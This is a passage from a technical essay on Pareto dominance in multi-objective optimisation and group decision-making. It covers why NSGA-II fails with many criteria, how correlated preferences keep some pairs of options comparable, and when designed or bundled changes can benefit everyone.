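More recent work also suggests that extra criteria can make Pareto-optimal options easier to reach. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) found that the number of Pareto-optimal options rose with the number of criteria. With four criteria, local search that started from good options for a single criterion could reach the networks containing 95.6% of the Pareto-optimal options.

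The undominated share depends on more than the number of criteria. *Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation* (2026) constructed problems with two criteria and sampled 10,000 options from each. On one problem, about 10 options were undominated, as the independent-preferences model predicts. On others, about 100, 300 or 1,000 were undominated, and on one problem all 10,000 were. Two directly opposed criteria can leave as many options undominated as 20 independent ones.

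### The proofs that corrected the explanation

The survey *Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2015) attributes the poor performance of most dominance-based algorithms to a high proportion of incomparable options, which was by then the standard explanation. It sorts the proposed remedies into seven families. Some relax dominance, while others replace it with a different ranking.

Zheng and Doerr analyzed NSGA-II mathematically on a problem where dominance could not explain any difference in results. In the two-criterion version, OneMinMax, each option is a string of zeros and ones, and the criteria are the number of zeros and the number of ones. Gaining a one always means losing a zero, so every option is Pareto-optimal. The algorithm must find every possible combination of scores, and there are 41 for a string of 40 digits.

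The four-criterion version splits the string into halves and counts the zeros and ones in each. A 40-digit string then has 21 × 21 = 441 possible combinations of counts. A three-criterion version counts the zeros in the whole string and the ones in each half. Every option is Pareto-optimal in both of these versions too.

Earlier proofs had shown that NSGA-II finds the whole front efficiently with two criteria if its population is at least four times the size of the front. Zheng and Doerr proved that with three or more criteria, NSGA-II almost certainly misses a constant fraction of the front for a number of generations that grows exponentially with the front's size. This holds even if the population is any fixed multiple of the front's size.

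The undominated share is 100% in every version, so it cannot be the reason NSGA-II succeeds with two criteria and fails with three. Zheng and Doerr traced the difference to crowding distance. With two criteria, sorting undominated options from best to worst on one criterion also sorts them from worst to best on the other, so an option has the same neighbours in both lists and they are close to it on both criteria. With more criteria, an option's neighbours in one list may be far from it on the others.

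They give an example with five undominated options, labelled A to E here:

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 101 | 0 | 200 |
| B | 101 | 99 | 0 | 200 |
| C | 0 | 200 | 99 | 101 |
| D | 0 | 200 | 101 | 99 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A and B are nearly identical, as are C and D. Option E differs from each of them by a total of 202 points across the four criteria, while A and B differ by only 4. But on criterion 1, E sits between A and B, which are 2 points apart on a range of 101. The same is true on the other three criteria, where E's neighbors are either A and B or C and D. Its crowding distance is therefore 8/101, or about 0.08, by far the lowest of the five. NSGA-II would discard E first, although dropping A or B would lose almost nothing.

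Ties make this worse. If many options have the same score on a criterion, all but two have neighbours with that score on both sides, so the criterion adds nothing to their crowding distance. With 40 digits and four criteria, each criterion has 21 possible scores, so at most 2 × 21 × 4 = 168 options can have a positive crowding distance. The smallest population Zheng and Doerr tried was 1,764, which makes 3,528 options after merging. At least 3,360 of them have a crowding distance of zero, and NSGA-II has to discard 1,764 of these at random, so it loses score combinations it had already found.

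In their experiments, NSGA-II made some early gains and then stalled. Raising the population to 112,896 helped only slightly. With three criteria and a population of 7,056, old and new options together covered an average of 291 of the 441 combinations after 1,000 generations.

GSEMO, a much simpler algorithm than NSGA-II, uses only dominance to decide which options to keep. It removes an option only when a new one is at least as good on every criterion. With four criteria, GSEMO found all 441 combinations after an average of 88,400 trials, while NSGA-II with its smallest population had not found them all after 1.76 million trials.

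Doerr, Korkotashvili and Krejca (2024), in *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem*, proved that NSGA-II also fails with four or more criteria on a problem in which most options are dominated. Its failure is therefore not limited to problems in which every option is Pareto-optimal, which might be dismissed as too unusual to matter. As the population reaches the front, the algorithm copies Pareto-optimal options it already has faster than it finds new ones. The top layer soon exceeds the population size, and selection then depends on crowding distance before the search has covered the front. Doerr and colleagues also point out that NSGA-III and SMS-EMOA start with the same dominance sorting but break ties differently, and provably succeed on many standard problems.

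### A repaired crowding distance

*A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (Zheng, Gao and Doerr, 2024) changes only this measure. The new version still sorts the options into one list per criterion. In each list, it finds the distance from each option to the closest one earlier in the list, measured across all criteria at once, then adds up each option's distances over the lists. In the example, E's score rises from 0.08 to 8. Among options with identical scores on every criterion, exactly one gets a positive distance, so the algorithm discards duplicates first.

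With this change, NSGA-II finds the complete front efficiently on four standard problems, including the two on which the original version fails. The proof relies on the algorithm never losing an option without keeping another that is at least as good on every criterion. This requires a population at least as large as the largest possible set of distinct score combinations in which none dominates another.

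That requirement becomes harder to meet as criteria multiply. On OneMinMax with 40-digit strings, the front has 41 combinations of scores with two criteria and 441 with four, but 14,641 with eight and about 9.8 million with 20. The repair stops NSGA-II from losing options by accident, but it does not shorten the list, because no option on this problem dominates another.

The correction therefore changes what follows from rare dominance, but not the counts of undominated options. An algorithm can work well even if dominance separates no options, provided that it is meant to collect a varied set and its second rule suits that purpose. But the proofs do not rule out rare dominance as a cause of some failures. Zheng and Doerr note that OneMinMax cannot test whether an algorithm approaches the front, because every option is already on it. The eight-criterion knapsack runs were slow to approach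 the front, and a shortage of comparable pairs may well have contributed.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not fully settled the matter. *GPU-accelerated Evolutionary Many-objective Optimization Using Tensorized NSGA-III* (2025) still states that dominance exerts much less selection pressure as criteria are added, and that NSGA-III compensates by managing diversity better. *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III* (2025) notes that nobody yet knows when and why that algorithm performs well. *Improved Runtime Guarantees for the SPEA2 Multi-Objective Optimizer* (2025) analyses SPEA2, which always removes an undominated option whose scores are the most duplicated in the population. This protects options with rare scores, which the original NSGA-II might discard at random.

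*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (Tang, Liang and Li, 2026) tested SEMO, a close relative of GSEMO that uses only dominance to decide which options to keep, on problems with 100 to 5,000 variables. On a route-planning problem with 100 cities, SEMO beat NSGA-II and two other established algorithms. On large problems it improved more slowly than they did, mainly because it never combined existing options to make new ones. Dominance was not the main obstacle there, although the study varied the size of the problems rather than the number of criteria.

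### What carries over to people

The counts for independent criteria apply equally to people who rank options independently. The effect of search probably carries over too, because drafting and negotiation usually weed out proposals that almost everyone dislikes before a vote. Dominance may therefore separate even fewer of the proposals on the ballot than of those in a random list.

What happened with NSGA-II also has a parallel in voting. When dominance leaves many options, the outcome depends on the rule the group uses to choose among them, and a bad outcome may be due to that second rule.

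An engineer, however, wants a varied set of designs, while a group of people usually has to settle on one option. As Zheng and colleagues describe the optimization process, a human decision maker picks one design from the set, using preferences that the criteria left out. Incomparable options are useful to that person because they show what the choices are. In a group, the members' preferences are already the criteria, and nobody outside the group has further preferences that could settle the choice without overriding someone.

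Engineers can also change the criteria. In one experiment, Ishibuchi and colleagues added the sum of all the scores to each score, so that a large overall gain could outweigh a small loss on one criterion. NSGA-II then found options with clearly higher sums, but the options were less varied. Doing the same with people would require measuring one person's gain against another's loss, which dominance was meant to avoid.

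Ishibuchi and colleagues add that almost all the difficulties disappear if one can choose a few important criteria and ignore the rest. A designer may do that, but a group that ignored most of its members would no longer be seeking everyone's agreement. Leaving people out is harmless only if it does not change which options dominate which, as when each person left out ranks the options the same way as someone who remains.

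The studies that Ishibuchi and colleagues reviewed used at most 50 criteria, and one of the larger practical problems, scheduling nurses' shifts, had 25. But a public decision can affect millions of people. If their preferences were independent, dominance would fail far more completely than in any of these experiments.

But people's preferences may overlap more than an engineer's criteria do. Designers tend to list criteria separately because they conflict, as cost and speed do, and two criteria that always ranked designs the same way would be redundant. A town's residents aren't chosen because they disagree, and many may want the same things.

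## How shared preferences keep some pairs comparable

People's preferences are rarely independent. Most diners prefer fresh fish to stale fish, and most commuters prefer a short journey to a long one. Defenders of Pareto dominance argue that the independent-preferences model leaves out these shared preferences and so overstates how many pairs are incomparable. They are mathematically right for any group that is a random sample of a large population. But how much shared preferences reduce incomparability in a very large group depends on how many pairs have almost no dissenters, which is hard to measure.

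### The support-share formula

Take two options, a and b, and let p be the support share of a in the population. If nobody is indifferent, all n members of a random group prefer a with probability p<sup>n</sup>, and all prefer b with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Different pairs have different support shares, so the comparable share is an average over pairs:

comparable share = average of p<sup>n</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

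In the independent-preferences model every p is 1/2, which gives 2<sup>1−n</sup> as before. Any other value of p makes the sum larger, so for a randomly chosen group, dominance is least likely when preferences are independent. Conflicting criteria such as price and quality can make it even less likely, because they are not a random sample.

Shared preferences help less as the group grows, even when almost everyone prefers the same option. If 99% of a population prefer a to b, ten randomly chosen people are unanimous about 90% of the time, 100 people about 37% of the time, and 1,000 people about 0.004% of the time.

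For two people, the comparable share is the agreement rate, A. For three people it is (3A − 1)/2, whatever the support shares of the individual pairs. If p is a pair's support share, p<sup>2</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>2</sup> equals 1 − 2p(1 − p), and p<sup>3</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>3</sup> equals 1 − 3p(1 − p), so both comparable shares depend only on the average of p(1 − p) across pairs. If two people agree on 75% of pairs, three people agree on 62.5%. With four or more people, the agreement rate alone does not determine the comparable share.

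As n grows, p<sup>n</sup> shrinks to zero unless p is exactly 1, so the comparable share tends to the fraction of pairs on which the whole population agrees. For a given large n, p<sup>n</sup> is close to e<sup>−n(1−p)</sup> when p is near 1, so the pairs that contribute much to the comparable share are those with about one dissenter in n or fewer. For a group of a million, that means at most about one dissenter per million people.

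### A model with common and private tastes

To get numbers, we need an assumption about how support shares vary from pair to pair. A convenient one is the one-factor normal model. Each option has a quality that everybody perceives in the same way, and each person adds a private taste for it. Both follow normal distributions. For a pair of options, person i's preference for a over b is then

X<sub>i</sub> = √r × Z + √(1 − r) × e<sub>i</sub>

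where Z is the common advantage of a over b, e<sub>i</sub> is person i's private leaning, and both are standard normal variables. Person i prefers a if X<sub>i</sub> is positive. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two people's preferences. At r = 0 only private taste matters, and the model reduces to independent preferences.

Bankers use the same mathematics for loans. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (Palaisti, 2026) describes a common factor that affects all borrowers, as a recession would, and separate luck for each borrower. The chance that everyone prefers *a* corresponds to the chance that every loan in a portfolio defaults when each has a 50% chance of doing so.

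Given Z, the support share is p = Φ(Z√(r/(1 − r))), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At r = 1/2 the square root equals 1, so p = Φ(Z), which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The averages of p<sup>n</sup> and (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> are then both 1/(n + 1), so the comparable share is 2/(n + 1). For 100 people this is about 2%, compared with about 10<sup>−30</sup> if preferences were independent.

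For other values of r there is no such simple formula, but we know how fast the share falls. The comparable share is twice the chance that n equally correlated normal variables are all positive. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020) proved in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* that this chance falls like n<sup>1−1/r</sup>, apart from factors that involve the logarithm of n. Palaisti derives the same exponent in the form −(1 − r)/r.

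A rough calculation shows where this exponent comes from. When the common advantage Z is large, the share of dissenters is about e<sup>−Z²r/(2(1−r))</sup>, because a dissenter's private leaning must outweigh Z. The chance of a common advantage of at least Z is about e<sup>−Z²/2</sup>, which is the share of dissenters raised to the power (1 − r)/r. For n people to agree unanimously, the share of dissenters must be about 1/n or less, so the probability of unanimity is about (1/n)<sup>(1−r)/r</sup>.

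The share of comparable pairs therefore falls as a power of n, rather than exponentially as it does under independence. The rate depends strongly on r. Ignoring logarithmic factors, if the group becomes ten times as large, roughly a thousandth of the comparable pairs remain at r = 1/4, where the power is 3, and about three-quarters remain at r = 0.9, where it is 1/9.

The correlation r is hard to observe, but the agreement rate is easy to measure. Pinasco and colleagues quote a classic result by Sheppard: two normal variables with correlation r are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). Two people agree if both variables are positive or both are negative, so A = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Solving for r gives

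r = cos(π(1 − A))

At r = 1/2, two people agree on two-thirds of pairs. The table shows the comparable share for several agreement rates. The first two rows come from the exact formula and the rest from numerical integration.

| Agreement rate (A) | Correlation (r) | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.2% | about 10<sup>−28</sup>% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
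| 67% | 0.5 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 35% | 12% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 86% | 0.9 | 61% | 41% | 28% | 11% |

These figures are the strongest argument for dominance in large groups. If two strangers agree on 86% of pairs, a million people would all agree on about one pair in nine. If their preferences were independent, just 20 people would all agree on only about one pair in 500,000.

Even when only a small share of pairs is comparable, dominance can rule out many options on a long list. Suppose that A is 75% and a million people consider 1,000 options. Only one pair in 500 is comparable, but the option with the highest common quality is the better one in many of those pairs. Under the model, it dominates about 140 of the other 999, so the group could eliminate those without anyone objecting.

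However, the comparable pairs are mostly those whose options differ greatly in quality. With A at 75%, a million people are usually unanimous only if the common advantage Z exceeds about three standard deviations, which is the gap between an option in roughly the top 2% for quality and one in the bottom 2%. If a committee has already removed the poor proposals, few pairs on the shortlist differ by that much, so few can be ranked by dominance.

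### How much depends on the last few dissenters

Support shares may not follow the normal model, and the agreement rate does not show whether they do. For example, two random people could agree on about 75% of pairs in each of three populations.

- In the first, about 85% of people rank all the options in one order and the rest rank them in exactly the reverse order. Every pair then has the same 85–15 split.
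- In the second, the one-factor normal model holds with r = 0.71.
- In the third, half of a long list of options is good and half is bad. Everyone prefers each good option to each bad one, but people rank the options within each half independently.

| Group size | Two opposite orders | One-factor normal model | Good and bad halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 people | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
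| 10 people | 21% | 35% | 50% |
| 100 people | 0.00001% | 12% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 people | practically 0 | 0.2% | 50% |

At a given agreement rate, the comparable share is lowest in the population where every pair is equally divisive, and highest in the one where people agree completely on some pairs and divide evenly on the rest. For a million people, a measured agreement rate of 75% is therefore consistent with almost any comparable share between zero and one half.

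A less drastic change would be to describe the support shares with a beta distribution, another standard model for fractions, instead of deriving them from normal variables. At an agreement rate of 86%, this would lower the comparable share for a million people from 11% to about 6%.

A little noise reduces the chance of unanimity far more. Suppose that on each pair, one person in 1,000 answers at random, through a mistake or for some private reason. The agreement rate falls only from 75% to 74.95%. But no support share can exceed 99.95%, and the chance that a million people are unanimous on any given pair falls to about 10<sup>−217</sup> at most. The chances of 0.2% in the normal model, 11% at the higher agreement rate and 50% for good and bad halves all fall to nearly zero.

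Defenders of the second view therefore have good grounds to reject the independent model's figures for small and medium groups. To extend the view to a million people, they have to show that on some pairs the number of dissenters is close to zero. A survey of a few thousand people cannot establish this, because it cannot distinguish a dissenting share of one in a million from one in 100,000.

### What real preferences show

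Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2019) compared the independent-preferences model with 21 sets of real preferences in *Bottom-up approaches to achieve Pareto optimal agreements in group decision making*. They made the comparison because they wanted subgroups of people who trust one another to find undominated options for the whole group, which would be pointless if nearly every option was undominated anyway.

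The datasets range from 6 options to 3,072. They include 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, ballots from elections in Glasgow and Minneapolis, film ratings, and students' preferences about the details of a party. For each dataset, Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues formed up to 1,000 random groups of each size from three to nine people. They calculated the average share of undominated options and compared it with O'Neill's formula for independent preferences.

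They also classified the datasets by how much people's preferences conflicted. They measured how strongly people's rankings correlated and how much the top tenths of those rankings overlapped, then matched each dataset to artificial populations built from 1 to 20 clusters of like-minded people, where more clusters meant more conflict. The published lists include 20 of the 21 datasets.

| Conflict | Examples | Average gap below the independent model |
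|---|---|---|
| Low (5 datasets) | films, T-shirt designs, a skating championship | 0.30 |
| Mild (10 datasets) | sushi, university courses, the Glasgow election | 0.17 |
| High (5 datasets) | a party, a symposium, zone planning | 0.07 |

The gap is the difference between the share of options that are undominated and the share the model predicts. For example, the gap is 0.30 if 60% of the options are undominated and the model predicts 90%. Only two datasets, the symposium and one about a tram, matched or exceeded the model's predictions as groups grew.

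The artificial populations showed the same pattern. For groups of seven choosing among 1,000 options, the undominated share rose faster and faster as the average correlation between rankings fell, but it stayed below 50%. The independent-preferences model gives 40% for that case.

*Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the study, explains why real preferences differ from the model. Some films and books are popular with almost everybody, and readers or viewers often form clusters with similar tastes. A new member whose tastes resemble an existing member's removes few comparable pairs.

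The low-conflict gap is large enough to be good evidence that shared tastes help small groups, but some of it may have other causes. The real datasets contain ties, which the formula rules out. Somebody who is indifferent between two options cannot block dominance, so ties alone would lower the undominated share. The film data come from ten people who had all rated the same 298 films, and people who watch the same films may have unusually similar tastes. Five of the datasets cover only nine people each, so each allows just one group of nine.

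Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues stress that the average share of undominated options never reached 100%, even with nine people and a short list. This is weaker evidence than the gaps, because the independent model also predicts less than 100%, at about 98% for nine people and ten options.

They doubt that their approach would be useful when very large groups need to agree, because the undominated share still seemed to grow exponentially with the number of people. Their data cannot settle this, since groups of nine provide little information about the rare dissenters who decide the outcome in a city. In the three populations compared above, between 21% and 50% of pairs are comparable for a group of ten, but for a group of a million the share ranges from practically none to half.

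### Experiments with correlated criteria

Researchers in optimization can set the correlation between criteria directly, which separates its effect from the other differences between real datasets. Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, built artificial problems in which every pair of criteria had the same correlation. The options were the 262,144 possible strings of 18 zeros and ones, few enough to check them all.

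With five criteria, the share of options that were Pareto-optimal fell from about 10% (roughly 26,000 options) to about 0.001% (about three) as the correlation between the criteria rose from −0.2 towards 1. With two criteria, it fell only from about 0.01% to 0.001%, even though the correlation varied over its whole range. Verel and colleagues concluded that correlation affects the size of the Pareto-optimal set as much as the number of criteria does.

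Adding criteria raises the undominated share much less when they mostly agree with the ones already there. Going from two criteria to five multiplied the share by about 1,000 at a correlation of −0.2, but by about ten at 0.9. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* confirms that, with two to four criteria, the number of Pareto-optimal options falls as correlation rises.

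Positive correlation also makes small improvements easier to find. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues, 2012) counts an option as a local optimum if changing any one of its 18 digits never produces an option that dominates it. On one type of problem with two criteria, the average number of local optima fell from 82,093 (about 31% of options) at a correlation of −0.9 to 672 (about 0.3%) at 0.9. This happens because a change that improves one criterion probably improves the other when the two have a strong positive correlation.

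Large groups benefit from a limit on how negatively correlated their members' preferences can be. Verel and colleagues note that n criteria cannot all have pairwise correlations below −1/(n − 1). Two criteria can be exact opposites, but the lowest correlation that three can all share is −0.5. For 1,000 people, it is about −0.001. A large group can easily include some people with exactly opposite preferences, but its members cannot all strongly disagree with one another.

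*Behavior of EMO Algorithms on Many-Objective Optimization Problems with Correlated Objectives* (Ishibuchi, Akedo and colleagues, 2011) tests how correlation between criteria affects search algorithms. It starts with a two-criterion knapsack problem of 500 items and adds as many as eight more criteria. The new criteria are random in one version, while in another each is 90% one of the original two and 10% random.

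With random criteria, NSGA-II slowed down as it had in the earlier knapsack experiments. Going from two to ten correlated criteria barely changed the undominated share or the speed of progress. Adding correlated criteria somewhat slowed MOEA/D, which relies on weighted scores instead of dominance.

In a third version, each new criterion was one of the original two plus or minus a small multiple of the other. NSGA-II then found better solutions to the original two-criterion problem than when it was run on that problem directly, because the extra criteria kept its population more varied. Adding criteria can therefore help a search if they introduce little new conflict.

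The correlation in these experiments was very high. A criterion that is 90% an original one and 10% random has a correlation of about 0.99 with the original and ranks about 96% of pairs the same way. The ten criteria effectively formed two groups, with nearly identical criteria in each. The number of distinct viewpoints can therefore matter more than the number of criteria, but we can't infer from this result what happens with a million people whose tastes overlap only moderately.

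Van der Blom, Deist and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Properties of Real-World Optimisation Problems through a Questionnaire*, collected descriptions of 45 real problems from researchers and practitioners. Of the 32 problems with at least two criteria, 17 (53%) had some correlation between criteria. Eight of the 32 were many-objective problems, with 4 to 20 criteria. Four of these eight had correlated criteria, two did not, and the respondents did not know about the other two.

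Van der Blom and colleagues warn that the responses are not representative, since many came through personal contacts. The counts also group positive correlations with negative ones, and negative correlations make dominance rarer. The counts still support the modest claim that real criteria are often not independent.

### Dropping redundant criteria

If some criteria nearly repeat others, an engineer may be able to leave them out. This is called objective reduction. Ishibuchi and colleagues describe the usual procedure in three steps:

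1. Search for undominated options using all the criteria.
2. Use the options found to decide which criteria to remove.
3. Search again using only the remaining criteria.

Researchers often report good results even though the first search relies on an algorithm that may perform badly with many criteria. Ishibuchi and colleagues suggest that this search may already work well when only a few criteria really matter, and their experiment with ten correlated criteria supports this.

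Removing a criterion leaves dominance unchanged only if, whenever one option dominates another on the remaining criteria, the removed criterion ranks them in the same order. High correlation with the other criteria does not guarantee this. In the example of Ines, Jon and Kim, leaving out any one person would make at least one more pair of options comparable, so none of the three is redundant.

Dominance depends on which rankings occur, not on how many people hold each one, so a large population can sometimes have the same comparable pairs as a small one. If a million people hold only three different rankings between them, three people who each hold a different one of those rankings have exactly the same comparable pairs as the whole million.

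This fact also counts against the second view. A ranking held by one person has the same effect on dominance as one held by 999,000. An engineer who drops a nearly redundant criterion may accept a small error in the trade-offs, but a group that drops a nearly typical member may remove the only person who objects to a change, and so appear unanimous when it is not.

### How one opposed pair removes every comparison

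In the extreme case, two people rank the options in exactly opposite orders. No pair of options is then comparable, and adding more people cannot change that. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues prove that every option is undominated in this case, however much everyone else agrees.

Dominance can therefore fail to eliminate any option even when a population's agreement rate is extremely high. Suppose 99.9% of people rank all the options in one order and 0.1% rank them in reverse. Two random people agree with probability 99.8%, and a random group of ten is unanimous about 99% of the time. But a group of 1,000 includes both sides 63% of the time, and a group of 10,000 almost always does. When both sides are present, every option is undominated, including the one that 99.9% of the population ranks last.

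Two people rarely have exactly opposite rankings when the list is long and tastes are varied. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so if two people's rankings are independent, the probability that they are exact opposites is less than one in three million. Shared tastes make it even lower. But dominance fails just as completely if some two people disagree about each pair, even if it is a different two each time. Any two of Ines, Jon and Kim agree on at least two of the six pairs, so no two of them are opposites, but all three agree on only one.

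## Whether improvements for everyone can be designed when random pairs are incomparable

People who draft a proposal usually find out who would object, change the terms and perhaps pay those who would lose, so the options people vote on are not random pairs. Supporters of the third view therefore think the share of comparable pairs is the wrong test. Their case is strong for small groups and for changes that affect few people. For large groups, it depends on terms that can differ from person to person, such as payments.

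### A direction that benefits everyone

Suppose a policy has d adjustable features. For a bus service, these might be the fare, the frequency and the time of the last bus. Each person has a preferred direction of change, a list of d numbers showing how strongly they want each feature raised or lowered. A small change benefits someone if it points less than 90 degrees away from their preferred direction.

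In 1962 James Wendel worked out the chance that some change benefits all n people when their preferred directions are random:

2<sup>1−n</sup> × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

The theorem assumes that the directions are independent, that each person is as likely to have any direction as its exact opposite, and that in any set of d directions, none is a linear combination of the others (Goyal and Rademacher, 2011, *Lower Bounds for the Average and Smoothed Number of Pareto Optima*).

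The proof counts regions, taking the line along which each person wants to move as fixed and letting a coin toss decide which way. The n tosses have 2<sup>n</sup> equally likely results. Each person is indifferent to changes at right angles to their line, and these n boundaries divide the possible changes into regions. Each region suits everyone for exactly one result of the tosses, so the chance of a common direction is the number of regions divided by 2<sup>n</sup>. With two features, the n boundaries cut the plane into 2n sectors, so three people have a common direction with probability 6/8, or 75%. With d features, the number of regions is twice the sum in square brackets.

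This argument relies only on the coin tosses. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) proves that the formula still holds even if people's lines are related, for instance because most people care mainly about the fare.

*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) restates the formula as the chance that n − 1 fair coin tosses give at most d − 1 heads. If n is no larger than d, the chance is 1. If n = 2d, it is exactly 1/2, because 2d − 1 tosses are as likely to give at most d − 1 heads as to give more. With one feature, the only possible changes are up and down, so the formula reduces to 2<sup>1−n</sup>, the share of pairs that are comparable under independent preferences.

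The table compares a designed change with a random one for a policy with ten features.

| People (n) | Chance that one random change benefits everyone | Chance that some change benefits everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 91% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0000001% | 3% |
| 40 | about 10<sup>−10</sup>% | 0.05% |
| 100 | about 10<sup>−28</sup>% | about 10<sup>−16</sup>% |

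With 20 people, a direction that benefits everyone exists half the time. When it does, such directions make up an average of one in 524,288. A random search would almost certainly miss them, but a designer who knew everyone's preferred direction could find one by solving 20 linear inequalities. This is the third view's best evidence that random pairs are the wrong test.

When people's directions are drawn independently from the same smooth distribution, a common direction is least likely in Wendel's symmetric case. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) credits this result to Wagner and Welzl, and *The minimum neighborliness of a random polytope* (2023) adds that only distributions balanced in this way make it equally unlikely. If most people want cleaner buses, a common direction is more likely than the table suggests.

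But the table also shows how quickly design fails once there are more than twice as many people as features. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) finds that success goes from probable to improbable in a narrow range around n = 2d, even when preferences take only a few distinct values. With 1,000 people, the chance of a common direction is 99.9% for 550 features and less than 0.1% for 450. For a million people and 1,000 features, the chance starts with nearly 300,000 zeros after the decimal point.

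When people's preferences lean the same way, a change that improves things for everyone can be found in larger groups. But as with rankings, adding more people eventually rules out such a change if every possible change has at least a small share of opponents. Two people with exactly opposite preferred directions also rule it out, however many features there are.

### Swapping objects

Adding people reduces comparability less when most of them are indifferent to a change. Suppose n people each hold one of n objects, rank the objects at random, and care only about what they hold themselves. Two random allocations are almost never comparable, because nearly everyone holds a different object in each, and all of those people would have to prefer the same allocation. For 100 people, the chance is about 4 in 10<sup>30</sup>.

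Yet it is easy to improve on a random allocation. Two people both gain from swapping objects if each prefers the other's, which happens with probability 1/4. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of people, so the expected number of swaps that benefit both traders is n(n − 1)/8, or about 11 for ten people and 1,238 for 100. Since everyone else is indifferent, each of these swaps is a Pareto improvement.

Here the number of improvements rises with the number of people, n, whereas dominance between random pairs becomes rarer. A swap affects only two people, so the chance that both prefer it stays at 1/4, while the number of possible swaps grows roughly with the square of n.

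Beneficial swaps eventually run out, because each one moves both traders up their own rankings by at least one place. A group of 100 people can therefore make at most 4,950 of them. The example also depends on the objects being private. If the group is choosing one tax rate or one set of rules for everybody, people cannot trade for different outcomes, and a change may affect them all. Even with private objects, someone who envies a trader's new possession is no longer indifferent to the swap.

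### Packages of yes-or-no decisions

A group can also look for improvements by combining decisions. With q yes-or-no decisions, it can choose from 2<sup>q</sup> packages, or about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 decisions. Suppose a package's score on each criterion is the sum of the scores of its accepted decisions. In the worst case, the number of undominated packages then grows exponentially with q, even with only two criteria.

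Moitra and O'Donnell (2018), in *Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts*, show that such cases are fragile. They use smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced to explain why a standard optimization method is fast in practice despite having very slow worst cases. An adversary chooses the scores, but random noise then changes each one slightly. A number φ limits how tightly a score's probability can be concentrated, so less noise means a higher φ. With n criteria, of which one can be completely arbitrary, the expected number of undominated packages is at most

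2 × (4φ(n − 1))<sup>n(n−1)/2</sup> × q<sup>2(n−1)</sup>

For a fixed number of criteria, this bound grows only as a power of q, while the number of packages doubles with every extra decision. With four criteria the power is 6, compared with about 97 in an earlier bound by Heiko Röglin and Teng.

Goyal and Rademacher prove that when scores are random and symmetric around zero, the average number of undominated packages is at least 2<sup>1−n</sup> × [C(q−1, 0) + … + C(q−1, n−1)]. One of their proofs uses Wendel's theorem, with decisions in place of people and criteria in place of features. A package is undominated if it has the highest total score under some positive weighting of the criteria, and Wendel's formula gives a lower limit on how often such a weighting exists.

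The table gives both limits for 100 decisions whose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, using φ = 1.

| Criteria (n) | Undominated packages, at least | Undominated packages, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 1,238 | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| 4 | 20,225 | 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 5 | 245,386 | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| 6 | 2.4 million | no useful limit |

With up to four criteria, practically every package is dominated, so a status quo that nobody has optimized can almost certainly be improved on every criterion. With six criteria, the upper limit on the number of undominated packages exceeds the total number of packages, so it doesn't guarantee that any package is dominated.

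If scores are symmetric and independent, any one alternative package is better for all n people with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>. A package of q decisions has fewer than 2<sup>q</sup> alternatives, so the chance that at least one is better for everyone is below 2<sup>q−n</sup>. For 100 decisions and 120 people, that is less than one in a million. For such an improvement to remain likely as the group grows, the number of decisions has to grow about as fast.

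### Bundling gains and paying those who lose

These models assume that a decision is as likely to harm a person as to help them. Bundling works much better when decisions bring gains on average. Suppose each of three villages wants a project that would give it a gain of 5 and each of the other two a loss of 2. Any single project would leave two villages worse off, but all three projects together would give every village a net gain of 5 − 2 − 2 = 1.

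Adopting enough projects together can leave everyone better off, even in very large groups. Suppose each project brings each person an average gain of 1, with a standard deviation of 5, and that the gains follow independent normal distributions. A single project harms 42% of people. But if a million people adopt 800 such projects as one package, the chance that anyone ends up worse off is below 1%. For eight billion people, 1,250 projects are enough, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

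The most important assumption here is that nobody loses systematically. A person who loses 1 on average from each project is almost certain to be worse off after 800 of them. If one person in 10,000 is in that position, a population of a million contains about 100 people with good reason to veto the package.

Payments can compensate people who would otherwise consistently lose. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed in 1896 that parliaments should vote on each item of public spending together with a plan for sharing its cost. According to *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023), Wicksell argued that if an item's benefits exceed its cost, some division of the cost must make it worthwhile for everyone. *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) describes the aim as guaranteeing that each person's benefit is in line with the tax they pay.

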